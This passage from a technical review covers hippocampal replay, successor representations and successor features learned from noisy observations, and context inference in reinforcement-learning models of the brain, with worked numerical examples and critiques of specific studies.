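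The model does not match the recordings of reduced reward. Its combined version uses the size of prediction errors but not their sign, so it switches to reverse replay when reward falls as well as when it rises, while rats show less reverse replay when reward falls. The model also does not specify when replay should start or how much there should be. Diekmann and Cheng criticise the forward replay in Mattar and Daw's model. Mattar and Daw's program gives every step a tiny minimum Gain and adds these minimums along a sequence, so it favours longer sequences when there is nothing to learn. When Diekmann and Cheng applied the minimum only once per sequence, the program produced fewer sequences during simulated sleep. Some of its apparent success at explaining sleep replay may therefore come from this detail.

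### Planning a choice or preserving a memory

If replay prepares an animal for its next choice, the paths it depicts should be related to what the animal does next. Pfeiffer and Foster found in 2013 that replay in an open arena depicted paths to a remembered goal before rats travelled there. *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences* reports a similar result and links replay to rats' future actions even on trials where they made mistakes. But a match between replay and a later path does not show that the replay caused the choice. Pfeiffer (2018) notes in the review *The content of hippocampal "replay"* that replay might also be an incidental product of existing connections between neurons.

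In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018), Momennejad and colleagues used brain imaging while people learned about changed rewards and then had to revise their earlier plans. People who reactivated earlier states more during rest were better at replanning. Functional imaging is too slow to reveal sequences lasting a fraction of a second, so the study can't show whether these people replayed paths in order. The result also gives little reason to prefer SR-Dyna to Dyna-Q, because a stored successor representation can handle many reward changes without further replay.

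*Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) gives the strongest evidence in rats against the idea that replay is used for planning. Replay did not predict the animals' next choices. It favoured places where rats had found reward earlier over the current goal, and also places they had not visited recently. A theory in which replay plans the coming run predicts neither preference. The strengths in Diekmann and Cheng's model could explain the preference for old reward sites, but nothing in their model favours places the animal has not visited recently.

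Rats that had to avoid a shock showed little sign of planning either. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, nearly all replay took place at the main reward site, where the animals waited ten seconds between trials. Replay did not favor the arms they would have to choose between, or safe arms over shock arms. Replay events just before a choice were rare and occurred in only two of the four rats. One of these rats twice replayed a shock arm and then a safe one, as if deliberating, but the experimenters had left it only one arm to enter on those trials.

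These results count against the idea that replay mainly selects the next path. They count less strongly against the broader idea that replay improves future choices, because an animal may need an old goal again. In *Prioritizing replay when future goals are unknown*, Sagiv, Akam and colleagues (2024) build on this broader idea to explain why the destinations of replay lag behind current goals. They propose that replay builds a map of routes to places that might become goals later. If a rat already knows the way to today's goal, replaying that route gains nothing. For example, a route to another possible goal is worth replaying if the rat could improve it by 4 units, even if the chance of needing it is only 0.1.

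Forgetting gives another reason to replay neglected places. Antonov, Gagne and colleagues combined a version of Gain and Need with action values that fade unless the agent updates them (*Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, 2022). Suppose a route is worth 10, but its stored value has faded to 6, and the alternative is worth 7. The agent would now choose the alternative, so a replay that restores the old value improves its choice by 3, which is the replay's Gain. Diekmann and Cheng suggest that such forgetting could explain an experiment in which rats worked for food or water. When the experimenters restricted one of the two, the rats sought it out, but their replay shifted towards the other.

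Replay may also have different uses at different times. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more useful. After feedback, when no choice was imminent, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. The second pattern resembles what Gillespie and colleagues found in rats. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues had concluded from earlier work that replay probably supports both memory and decisions. The review *The hippocampus as a generative model* proposes that replay trains an internal model and protects it from forgetting, which would improve later behaviour without determining the next choice.

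Interrupting the replay of particular paths would test its function better than recording it. If replay plans the next run, interrupting it should change that run. If it preserves memories, the animal should do worse later, when it needs the path that wasn't replayed. Suppressing ripples is less selective, but in one experiment that Russek and colleagues describe, suppressing them while rats performed a task impaired learning only on trials where the correct turn depended on the previous trial. On those trials, the rats could not identify the state from what they saw. Russek and colleagues suggest that losing replay may have disrupted how the rats constructed an internal state, a step that SR-Dyna leaves out because it receives the state as input.

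## How can successor features be learned when the state is hidden?

Replay and the circuits that learn successor representations both take the agent's state as input, but the agent in Vértes and Sahani's 2019 model receives only noisy observations. From these it learns how hidden states follow one another, how to infer the present state, and which features of the state to expect in the future. They note that earlier models of how a brain might solve a POMDP dealt only with discrete hidden states and assumed the transition probabilities were known.

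The new model uses the same set of functions to describe what the agent believes, how states change, and what the successor features predict. A single matrix can therefore turn an uncertain belief into a prediction of the discounted future.

### A belief as a list of averages

A distributed distributional code (DDC) represents a probability distribution by the firing rates of many neurons. Each neuron i has a fixed encoding function ψᵢ(s), which assigns a number to every possible state s. If the agent knows the state, the neuron fires at ψᵢ(s). If the agent is unsure, the neuron fires at the average of that function over the agent's belief:

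μᵢ = E[ψᵢ(s)].

Suppose a rat is in one of two places and gives the left one a probability of 0.7. The first neuron's encoding function is 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, so it fires at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The second neuron's is 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, so it fires at 0.38. A third neuron can recover the probability of the left place by taking 8/7 of the first rate and subtracting 1/7 of the second, which gives 0.7. The same two weights work for any belief about these places. More generally, if some quantity is a weighted sum of the encoding functions, the same weighted sum of firing rates gives its expected value. If reward is such a sum, an agent needs only one set of weights to compute its expected reward.

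The idea predates its name, and the 2024 review *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* traces it to a 1998 proposal by Zemel and colleagues. In *Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models*, Vértes and Sahani (2018) turned it into a method for learning about hidden causes in data that do not change over time.

The code works only if the encoding functions are varied enough. A single neuron whose rate equals the rat's expected position would fire at 3 whether the rat was certainly at position 3 or equally likely to be at 2 or 4. A second neuron whose rate equals the average squared position would fire at 9 in the first case and 10 in the second, which distinguishes them. Many distributions can still fit a finite set of averages, so the 2018 method interprets the code as the most spread-out distribution that matches them all. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic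 Transfer* (2024) explains that adding functions makes the calculations more accurate.

### Linear steps between hidden states

The model's main assumption is about how states change. Vértes and Sahani assume that the expected features at the next step are a linear function of the present features:

E[ψ(s′) | s] = Tψ(s).

The matrix T previously listed the probabilities of moving between states, but now it acts on features. If every state has its own feature, the assumption always holds and T contains the same transition probabilities as before. With other features, the assumption can fail. In the chain from A through B to C, with water at B and C and food at C only, the features of A are (0, 0) and those of B are (1, 0). The step from A to B would require T to turn (0, 0) into (1, 0), but multiplying any matrix by a vector of zeros gives only zeros. Adding a third feature that equals 1 in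 every state solves the problem. With a large, varied set of features, the linear assumption is usually a good approximation.

### Learning to infer while asleep

The agent also needs a recognition model, which computes the new belief code from the previous one and the latest observation:

μₜ = f(μₜ₋₁, oₜ).

The agent cannot train this function on real experience, because it never finds out which state it was in. The solution comes from the wake-sleep algorithm, which Hinton and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 1995. In the sleep phase, the agent uses its current model of the world to simulate a sequence of hidden states and the observations they would produce. It generated the hidden states itself, so it knows the right answers. The recognition model sees only the simulated observations, and its weights W change in proportion to the error

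ψ(sₜ) − f(μₜ₋₁, oₜ).

The recognition model learns to represent uncertainty even though each training target is the code for one definite state. In the example of the two identical corridors, a faint smell is noticeable with probability 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. If a simulation visits both equally often, 70 per cent of the smells occur in A, so when there is a smell, the target for A's neuron is 1 on 70 per cent of occasions and 0 on the rest. The upward and downward corrections balance when the neuron's output is 0.7, which is the probability of A under Bayes' rule. Wenliang and Sahani (2019) prove in *A neurally plausible model for online recognition and postdiction* that, in general, fitting the sampled states by least squares also gives the best fit to the true average over the belief.

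This removes one obstacle to explaining how neurons could infer hidden states, because no neuron has to perform the division in Bayes' rule. Each synapse needs only its own input and the error at the neuron it feeds. But that neuron must receive the simulated state and the inferred state at the same time to compare them. Vértes and Sahani suggest that hippocampal replay could supply the simulations.

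### Learning the dynamics while awake

In the wake phase, the agent collects real observations and runs the recognition model on them. It then adjusts T so that each belief code predicts the next one:

ΔT = η(μₜ₊₁ − Tμₜ)μₜᵀ.

The superscript T on the last term makes μₜ a row vector, so each connection changes by the product of the receiving neuron's error and the sending neuron's activity. Fang and colleagues' rule for known states has the same form.

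Beliefs can stand in for states here because, when inference is correct, the average next belief equals the present prediction. For example, an agent that gives each corridor a probability of 0.5 notices the smell half the time, which raises its belief in A to 0.7. Otherwise its belief falls to 0.3. The average is 0.5, which was its belief before it sniffed. A T that predicts the average next belief therefore also describes how the hidden state moves.

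The two phases depend on each other, because recognition learns from simulations that T helps to generate, and T learns from the beliefs that recognition produces. This loop is not guaranteed to converge on the correct model. Vértes and Sahani noted in 2018 that even the original wake-sleep algorithm can fail to improve its fit to the data, which they attributed partly to its crude representation of beliefs. When they used a DDC instead, their models of artificial data, patches of natural images and handwritten digits were more accurate than those learned by the leading methods of the time. The 2019 wake phase adds further approximations. It measures error as the squared distance between firing rates, and it never uses later observations to revise an earlier belief.

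The 2019 simulations also used a simple recognition model, which multiplied the predicted code Tμₜ₋₁ and the coded observation by fixed weights and added the results. Adding is a poor match for Bayes' rule, in which the effect of an observation depends on the prior belief. In the corridors, the smell raises a belief of 0.5 by 0.2. A rule that always added 0.2 would turn a belief of 0.9 into 1.1, which is not a probability. Bayes' rule gives about 0.95. Training the weights would reduce such errors on average but could not remove them all.

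Wenliang and Sahani compared this design with one that multiplies the rate of each belief neuron by the rate of each observation neuron. Multiplying the rates lets the effect of an observation depend on the prior belief, but with 100 neurons of each kind it requires about 1,000,000 weights instead of 20,000. They tested DDC inference on an object that moved back and forth behind occasional obstructions. The DDC's estimates explained 53.5 per cent of the variance in the object's position, against 54.6 per cent for a particle filter, a standard method that tracks many guesses at once. So the code can support accurate inference in a changing world, but in this test the agent had the correct internal model from the start.

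### From a belief to its expected future

Once T is known, the successor features of a known state s follow from the same geometric series as before:

ψ(s) + γTψ(s) + γ²T²ψ(s) + … = (I − γT)⁻¹ψ(s).

If the agent does not know s, it can average both sides over its belief. The matrix does not depend on s, so the average affects only ψ(s), and the average of ψ(s) is the belief code μ. This gives the model's central result:

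expected successor features = (I − γT)⁻¹μ.

Vértes and Sahani call these distributional successor features. Multiplying them by the reward weights w gives the value of the belief.

Suppose the agent in the chain gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, every state has its own feature, and γ is 0.5. The belief code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). One step later the expected code is (0, 0.5, 0.5), and after two steps it is (0, 0, 0.5), because the half of the belief that began at B has reached the end of the run. The discounted sum is

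(0.5, 0.5, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0.5, 0.5) + 0.25 × (0, 0, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.75, 0.375).

With a reward of 8 at C, the belief has a value of 3, halfway between the values of A (2) and B (4).

With three states, an agent could have averaged two rows of M. A continuous space has no such rows, and predicting even a few steps ahead normally requires integrating over every position the agent might pass through. Using matching features for the belief and the prediction replaces these integrals with one matrix.

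### Three ways to obtain the matrix

The formula contains a matrix inverse, which neurons are unlikely to calculate directly. Vértes and Sahani propose three alternatives.

The agent can learn the matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ during sleep, by TD learning on the simulated hidden states. This resembles Dyna, since the agent can revise its predictions without moving. Alternatively, a recurrent network with connections γT and input μ can settle on the answer, in the way Fang and colleagues' network does for a known state. The network must settle before the next observation changes μ. Finally, the agent can learn the matrix while awake, by TD learning on its own sequence of beliefs. If U is the current estimate of the matrix, the error is

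δ = μₜ + γUμₜ₊₁ − Uμₜ.

This is the ordinary rule for successor features with belief codes in place of known features.

| Method | Source of the prediction | After T registers that a route has closed |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning in sleep | simulated hidden states | adapts after enough simulation |
| Recurrent network | T itself, at the moment of use | adapts at once |
| TD learning while awake | beliefs inferred from real observations | adapts as the agent travels the route again |

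All three give the same answer if the model of the world is correct and the recognition model infers the right beliefs. The proof uses the fact, illustrated by the smell example, that the agent's belief code after k steps is Tᵏμ when averaged over everything it might observe in those steps. The discounted sum of future beliefs therefore equals, on average, the discounted sum of predictions from T.

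The methods give different results when the agent's transition model T is wrong. Suppose T gives the step from A to B a probability of 0.8, although the step always succeeds. Sleep learning and the recurrent network both predict 0.2 discounted visits to C from A, but the correct number is 0.25. Learning while awake can still reach 0.25 if the observations are clear enough to keep the beliefs accurate. Vértes and Sahani therefore recommend it early in learning or when T is too simple for the environment. It loses this advantage when observations are poor, because the agent then has to rely on T to form its beliefs.

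Both kinds of TD learning need a separate error for each feature. In the final version of the paper, Vértes and Sahani connect these errors to two findings about dopamine neurons, both of which the model would account for. The neurons seem to compute reward errors from beliefs and not directly from sensations, and they also respond when a reward's sensory qualities change but its value does not. But with 100 features, the model needs 100 errors at every step, so the objection that dopamine broadcasts a single signal also applies here. The recurrent network avoids that objection, although learning its connections still requires a local error at each neuron.

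### A box with an internal wall

Vértes and Sahani tested the model in a square box with sides of length 1 and a wall inside. The simulated agent moved 0.06 in a random direction at each step. It observed only noisy readings of its coordinates, and the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than a step. When the agent stood 0.05 from the wall, about 31 per cent of its readings fell on the wrong side.

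The belief code had 100 neurons with Gaussian encoding functions 0.3 wide. The agent learned T and the recognition model over 50 cycles of wake and sleep, with 30,000 simulated samples and 50,000 real observations. The learned T pointed in sensible directions around the wall, and the inferred paths followed the true ones more closely than the raw readings did.

Three agents then learned successor features, one from the true position, one from the inferred belief and one from the raw reading, which it treated as exact. The discount factor was 0.99. With the true position or the belief, the values of a randomly moving agent dropped sharply across the wall, as they should when the way round is long. With raw readings, the wall had no visible effect on the values. A likely reason is that an agent close to the wall often gets a reading from one side and then a reading from the other. The TD rule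 processes this as a step through the wall, so predictions for each side spread to the other.

The third agent might have done better with a better policy, so a second experiment let all three agents improve their behaviour. In each of 500 rounds, every agent ran for 500 steps, updated its successor features and then acted on the new values. It compared directions of movement using a learned mapping from its current features and a possible action to the features expected one step later. The agents that used the true position or the belief learned to reach the reward. The agent that used raw readings remained far from optimal, judging by the rewards from 100 episodes with random starting points.

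### How much the experiments establish

The results show that an agent can learn the dynamics, the inference and the successor features from noisy observations, and then use them to find a reward. But they show little about how well the method compares with others. One reviewer of Vértes and Sahani's paper for the NeurIPS conference objected that they had not compared the method with any other way of solving POMDPs. The agent with raw readings is a weak baseline because it has no memory. If it could stand still and average four independent readings, it would halve its error to 0.05. A stronger baseline would have used a short window of past readings or a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving object through Gaussian noise.

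Vértes and Sahani also helped the agents represent the wall by cutting off a few of their features there. A bump of width 0.3 is broad in a box of length 1. If its centre lies 0.1 from the wall, it still responds at 80 per cent of its peak at a point 0.1 beyond the wall, so it blurs the two sides together. The researchers used the same kind of features for true and observed positions, so the cut probably doesn't explain why the agents differed. But some of what the agents represented about the wall was built in rather than learned. The researchers suggest that features of several sizes might make the cut unnecessary.

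The researchers took another shortcut in the sleep phase. To simulate a path, the agent must pick a definite next state, but T gives only the average features of that state, so the researchers drew each next position from a Gaussian distribution with the right mean. Near the wall, this could place some simulated steps on the far side. In the final version, the researchers write that it remains unclear how neural circuits could sample from such a model. A more conventional description of the dynamics would make sampling easier and still permit TD learning during wake or sleep, but it would lose the simple formula (I − γT)⁻¹μ and the network that computes it.

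In the second experiment, the agents updated their successor features only from episodes with a positive return. The researchers did this to speed up learning, but it biases the predictions. If a policy reaches the reward from some starting point in half its episodes, an agent that ignores its failures will learn to expect the reward every time. The filter may also have exaggerated the difference between the agents, since an agent that seldom succeeds gets few chances to learn. An animal that followed this rule would have to wait until an episode ended to learn from it, and would learn nothing from a failed search.

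Finally, the only uncertainty in the box was noise in the coordinates. The agent never had to tell apart two places that look identical or discover a hidden fact, such as which arm of a maze holds the food. A DDC can represent beliefs with several peaks, and some of Wenliang and Sahani's inferred beliefs had two peaks while the object was out of sight. It is still an open question whether the whole system could learn successor features under such conditions.

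### Looking for the code in the hippocampus

In *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, Ujfalussy and Orbán (2022) looked for a distributed distributional code (DDC) in the place cells of four rats foraging in an arena two metres wide. The rat's future position is less certain than its present one, so the belief about position should broaden as each theta sweep moves ahead of the rat. If the cells used a DDC, a broader belief would activate a wider variety of them, and a decoder could measure this broadening.

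In a preliminary test, the decoder detected the broadening in simulated cells that used a DDC. But in the rats, the decoded width stayed the same from the beginning to the end of each cycle in all eight recording sessions. Each cycle seemed to represent a single possible path, and the paths in successive cycles tended to veer to different sides of the rat's actual route. This pattern fits sampling, in which a population of neurons represents one possibility at a time and expresses uncertainty by varying from moment to moment.

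The two codes become equivalent when averaged over many theta cycles, as Ujfalussy and Orbán themselves point out. If the rat's belief in the left place is 0.7, a sampling code would represent the left in 70 per cent of theta cycles. The first neuron in the earlier example would then fire at 0.9 in those cycles and at 0.1 in the others, averaging 0.66, as in a DDC. But averaging twenty samples would take at least two seconds. A running rat could cross much of the arena in that time, and the recognition model needs an up-to-date code at every step.

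The study also does not rule out a DDC elsewhere or under other conditions. It mostly examined uncertainty about where the rat would go next. The rats presumably had a good idea of where they were, since the arena was familiar. A stronger test of Vértes and Sahani's model would make the rat's current position ambiguous.

### Two doors and the value of listening

Even with perfect inference and unlimited training, the model cannot account for the benefit of gaining information. A small example with two doors shows why. It is a gentler version of the tiger problem, a standard test that *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) also uses.

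Food lies behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Opening the correct door brings a reward of 10, opening the other brings nothing, and either choice ends the trial. The agent can also use one step to listen for a sound, which indicates the correct door 80 per cent of the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, opening a door at once is worth 5. Listening and then opening the door the sound indicates is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, so the agent should listen first.

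Let b be the agent's probability that the food is on the left. In Vértes and Sahani's model, the value of a belief is a weighted sum of firing rates, and each rate is an average over the belief, so the value is linear in b. If the agent has learned from a habit of opening the left door, V(b) = 10b. Listening moves b from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The values of these beliefs, 8 and 2, average 5, which is also the value before listening. After discounting, listening is worth 4.75, so the agent opens a door without listening.

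The same problem arises if, in earlier trials, the agent usually knew where the food was and opened the correct door. T then predicts food from either hidden state, and the line is flat at V(b) = 10, even when the agent has no idea which door to choose. Listening scores 9.5, which beats opening a door. But standing still without listening also scores 9.5, since that too leaves the food where it is, so the agent has no reason to prefer listening, even though it would provide information.

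An agent's possible future beliefs average to its present prediction, whatever it might observe next. If value is linear in beliefs, the average value of those future beliefs equals the value of the prediction, so an informative action is worth exactly as much as an uninformative one with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. Adding more encoding functions does not help, because their averages are also linear in the probabilities. This limit was unlikely to show up in the box, where the noise was the same everywhere and few actions gave the agent more information than others.

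The best possible value has a different shape. If the agent must open a door now, it should choose the more likely one, so its value is the larger of 10b and 10(1 − b), which forms a V with its lowest point at b = 0.5. Listening moves the agent from the bottom of the V to a point on one of its arms, where the value is 8 in either case. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) presents Sondik's theorem that optimal values are always piecewise linear and convex when the number of remaining steps is finite, which means that they consist of straight segments and never bend downwards. Sinha and Mahajan note that many algorithms for POMDPs exploit this shape.

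*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that when the value is convex, information never lowers it on average, ignoring any penalty for obtaining the information. But information may not raise the value either. For example, if b is already 0.9, listening changes it to about 0.97 or 0.69. The agent opens the left door in both cases, so the average value stays at 9.

Engineers met a similar problem with Q-MDP, an approximation that assumes the agent will see the true state from the next step onwards. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) lists undervaluing informative actions among Q-MDP's drawbacks. The flat line at the two doors comes from the same mistake of assuming that the agent's ignorance is about to disappear by itself.

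Vértes and Sahani suggest extending their model to store several policies, as Barreto and colleagues do, so that it can adapt to new tasks. This alone would not capture the benefit of listening at the doors. An agent with one policy for each door would value listening at 4.75 under both, so choosing the higher value would change nothing. To capture the benefit, the agent must consider each possible sound separately, pick the best policy for the belief that would follow, and then average the resulting values. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of POMDPs* (2012) does this with beliefs in a form closely related to a DDC, using a search that branches on possible observations as well as actions. The problem is therefore the single linear value, not the way beliefs are encoded. *Convex Is Back* (2025) takes another approach, replacing the linear value with a neural network that favours convex functions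 of the belief, but the agent would then lose the ability to revalue everything by changing w.

Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) keep that ability in *Successor Feature Sets*. They note that methods based on successor features usually make no provision for gathering information, and they address this with plans that specify a response to each observation. One such plan is to listen and then open the door that the sound favours, which is worth 7.6 wherever the food is. The agent stores the successor features of all useful plans, and when it learns the reward weights, it picks the plan with the highest value for its present belief. Each plan's successor features, and therefore its value, are still linear in the belief. The maximum of these linear values is a convex function of the belief, so listening gets its proper value.

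The number of plans grows extremely fast with their length. With three actions and two possible sounds, there are 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Brantley and colleagues therefore keep only the most extreme members of the set in a limited number of directions. This worked reasonably well in an 18-by-18 grid and other small problems, but the errors were larger when the agent was unsure of its state. Their method also needs an accurate model of the world before it starts, which Vértes and Sahani's agent has to learn.

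## Can simpler forms of inference replace a full belief over states?

Vértes and Sahani's agent uses its whole belief in every prediction, and Brantley and colleagues' agent also needs a growing set of plans. An agent could save some of this work by learning and acting as if its best guess of the state were certain. If it can see where it is, it could instead limit inference to the few facts that stay hidden, such as which arm of a maze holds the food.

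### Learning from one guess at a time

Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, rely on a single guess. Active inference is a theory in which an agent chooses actions that should bring preferred observations and also reduce its uncertainty. It combines the two aims in a quantity called expected free energy, which the agent tries to keep low. To avoid searching through every action sequence, Rangarajan and Rao calculate the free energy G of single states and add it up over the visits that the successor matrix M predicts:

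ν(s) = Σ M(s, s′) G(s′), summed over all states s′.

G replaces the reward in the usual formula for value. The agent computes a full belief using Bayes' rule, but the TD rule for M updates the row of only one state, so the agent has to choose one. It takes the most probable state or samples one from the belief, then updates that state's row as if it had observed the state.

Suppose corridors A and B look the same, but A always leads to food on the next step and B never does. With γ at 0.5, the correct predictions of food are 0.5 for A and 0 for B. A weak cue leaves the agent with a belief of 0.55 to 0.45, favouring A on half the trials and B on the other half. The agent updates only the row for the corridor it thinks more likely. When the belief favours A, food follows 55 per cent of the time, so the agent learns a value of 0.275 for A. When it favours B, food follows 45 per cent of the time,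 so the agent learns 0.225 for B. These predictions are nearly the same even though the corridors have opposite outcomes. Drawing the state at random according to the belief brings them even closer, to about 0.253 and 0.248. An agent that fits its predictions to the whole belief can recover the correct values, because only 0.5 and 0, weighted by the belief, give 0.275 when the belief favours A and 0.225 when it favours B.

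Acting on the best guess can also lead to bad choices. Suppose the agent stands at the two doors from the earlier example, with a belief of 0.55 that the food is on the left. If it has to open a door now, the guess does no harm, because the full belief also favours the left. But if it can listen first and treats its guess as certain, it values opening the left door at 10 and listening at 9.5, so it opens the door. The true values are 5.5 and 7.6, so listening is better. If the wrong door gave a shock worth −20, opening the left door would be worth 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 20 = −3.5, and the agent would still open it even if it could walk away. An agent using Vértes and Sahani's linear value would also fail to favour listening, but it would avoid the shock.

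Rangarajan and Rao mainly study planning over long distances. Their agent groups states that M links closely into larger units, such as rooms, and learns a routine for getting from each unit to the next. It then plans over these units instead of single steps. They compared it with an agent that used M only for single states.

| Task | Hidden from the agent | Planning over groups of states | Planning over single states |
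|---|---|---|---|
| Winding path in a 9-by-9 grid | nothing | reliable after about 750 training episodes | still fails after several thousand |
| 5-by-5 grid where a key unlocks the goal | nothing | succeeds | not reported |
| Five rooms, one with noisier readings | exact position | takes a longer, quieter route | not reported |
| Car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill | nothing | 8 decisions | 105 decisions |
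| Small, medium and large mazes with continuous movement | nothing | 4, 5 and 6 decisions | 135, 839, and no success in 20,000 |

In the last two rows, a whole routine counts as one decision, so the difference in behaviour looks larger than it is. In the small maze, the agent that made 4 decisions still took about 150 steps.

Only the five rooms and a noisy version of the winding path tested partial observability. In the five rooms, the agent usually had a 90 per cent chance of reading its position correctly, and otherwise read a neighbouring square. When one room on the shortest route was much noisier, the agent went around it. In the winding path, the method still found sensible groups when 80 per cent of readings were correct. When only 20 per cent were correct, the groups broke into pieces, and the agent got stuck near walls or circled at the boundaries between groups. A likely cause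 is blurred rows, as in the corridor example.

The formula for G does not explain the detour round the noisy room, although the detour looks like a preference for information. An agent that treats its next state as known has nothing left to learn about that state, so the two terms in the formula that depend on noise cancel exactly. Rangarajan and Rao report that noise did affect G in their simulations, so their program presumably penalizes it separately. Such a penalty would keep an agent out of noisy places even when it knew exactly where it was.

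The agent had the correct noise probabilities and was not compared with one that learned M from the full belief. A single guess therefore seems good enough when noise is mild, but how much worse it does in harder cases is unknown. The paper does not fit the model to data from animals or people, or test it against such data.

### Several maps and a weight for each

Madarasz and Behrens (2019), in *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*, assume that the agent sees its position but not the context, which in their tasks is mainly the current arrangement of rewards. A full belief over 64 positions and four contexts has 256 entries, but an agent that sees its position needs only four, one for each context.

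The agent stores several successor matrices, or maps, each learned under a policy that suits a group of similar reward arrangements. At every step it draws one map at random according to the weight it has given each, multiplies that map by the agent's current reward estimates, and usually takes the action with the highest value. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it uses the first map on four steps out of five on average.

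The weights come from comparing recent rewards with those the agent remembers from each context. For each position it visits, the agent averages the rewards it received from three steps before to three steps after, counting nearer ones more. Each context has its own record of these averages, which Madarasz and Behrens call a convolved reward map. The agent then updates the weights with a particle filter:

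1. Each of 100 particles holds a guess about which contexts produced the last ten observations. It proposes a context for the new observation, favouring contexts that appear often in its list and occasionally suggesting a new one.
2. The agent scores each proposal by how well that context's record matches the observed average, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.6.
3. The weight of a context is its share of the total score. The agent then copies particles in proportion to their scores and drops the rest.

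Suppose 70 particles propose context 1, whose record predicts an average reward of 3 at this position, and 30 propose context 2, whose record predicts 0. The agent observes 0. Under the bell curve, this observation is e^(9/5.12), or about 5.8, times as likely in context 2 as in context 1. The single missing reward therefore raises context 2's weight from 0.30 to 30 × 5.8 / (30 × 5.8 + 70), or about 0.71.

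These weights are not a belief about where the food is. In the basic version, all the maps share one set of reward estimates, so a wrong draw gives the agent a poor route to its goal but doesn't change the goal. A wrong draw should usually harm performance less than a wrong guess about the state.

Replay has the modest role of keeping the maps accurate. The agent infers the context from real rewards alone. Each map has its own store of up to 300 past steps, and the agent files each new step under the map that chose the action. After every real step, it replays five random steps from a map's store to update that map. Madarasz and Behrens write that their method does not depend on replay. They also gave replay to the competing algorithms, so their comparisons do not measure how much it contributed.

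The main algorithms for comparison were an agent with a single map and Barreto and colleagues' generalised policy improvement, which evaluates each action under every stored policy. The figures below, from Madarasz and Behrens's supplement, are in thousands and were obtained with each algorithm's best settings.

| Task | Inferred maps | Single map | Generalised policy improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
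| 8-by-8 maze, new goals announced: total steps (fewer is better) | 34.1 | 39.8 | 40.0 |
| Same maze with penalties, changes unannounced: total reward | 27.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Continuous maze, changes unannounced: total reward | 32.4 | 31.0 | 15.4 |

The first result is the cleanest. The start and goal changed every 20 runs, and the agent with inferred maps beat even an agent that always used a particular map for each quarter of the maze (38.5). But the agents were told each new goal, so this task tested the reuse of old routes more than the discovery of a hidden change.

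In the second task, much of the advantage came from exploration bonuses, which temporarily raised the agent's reward estimates. One bonus directed the search towards places where rewards usually occurred in the inferred context. Without any bonus, the agent with inferred maps scored 13.3 and the single-map agent 12.0. Generalised policy improvement scored 20.1 without a bonus, but it received a signal whenever the rewards changed. Among the controls, the best support for inference comes from an agent that drew its maps with equal weights. It scored only 21.6 even with both bonuses, so switching between maps at random does not explain the result. In the continuous maze, the small lead over a single map with a bonus was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

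### Inferring the context from cues

An agent that infers the context only from rewards gets its evidence late. In the T-maze with a light at the foot of the stem, it cannot use the light, so it has to choose an arm and see whether the food is there.

*Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes* (Passlack and MacAskill, 2026) compares this method with a cue-based one in a maze of this kind. The cue-based agent keeps a separate successor-feature map for each context, with the cues among the features. Successor features satisfy ψ(s) = φ(s) + γψ(s′), so under each map the agent should now observe ψ(s) − γψ(s′). The agent compares these predictions with what it actually observes and picks the most probable context. At the junction it can use the values it learned for that context, even though the light is out of sight.

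When the food stayed on one side for 50 trials at a time, both agents adapted to a switch, the reward-based agent in two or three attempts and the cue-based agent in one or two. When the side varied randomly from trial to trial, the cue-based agent chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, while the reward-based agent could not predict the side. Both agents took a random action on a fifth of their steps, which probably caused some of the errors.

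The cue-based agent had trouble when contexts shared many features, because it had to recognise a context before it could learn what distinguished it. The reward-based agent separated such contexts more reliably. Passlack and MacAskill therefore averaged the two agents' beliefs about the context during learning and relied on cues alone afterwards. This overcame the weaknesses of both agents. They suggest that the prefrontal cortex might supply the reward-based signal while the hippocampus learns the detailed maps.

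### Splitter cells and flickering maps

Some place cells, called splitter cells, fire differently in the same place depending on the route the animal has taken or is about to take. A single successor matrix over positions cannot reproduce this, because the row for a given place is the same on every trip. If the model has several maps, a cell's activity also depends on the inferred context. Suppose a cell should fire at a rate of 0.25 in the start box under one map and not at all under another. Its average rate there is then 0.2 on trips where the first map has a weight of 0.8, and 0.05 on trips where that weight is 0.2.

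Madarasz and Behrens tested this account with recordings by Grieves and colleagues from a maze with three goals and four routes. Two of the routes led to the central goal, and one of them was blocked whenever that goal held the reward. The simulated agent went through the same sequence of sessions as the rats. When a route was blocked, the agent detected the missing rewards and switched to another map. This is easier than solving Tolman's detour from scratch, because the agent had already practised the alternative in 500 training episodes.

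Decoding the route from activity in the start box distinguished all four routes in both the rats and the model, but not cleanly. Generalised policy improvement separated the routes more sharply than the rats' activity did, so the model's better match depends partly on the imprecision that comes from drawing maps at random. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Better Transfer Learning with Inferred Successor Maps* (2019), one reviewer asked whether generalised policy improvement would fit equally well with added noise, and the published comparison does not include that control. Another reviewer objected that the paper had not shown that the convolved reward maps were necessary. Models that represent one observation with several hidden states offer a different explanation of splitter cells.

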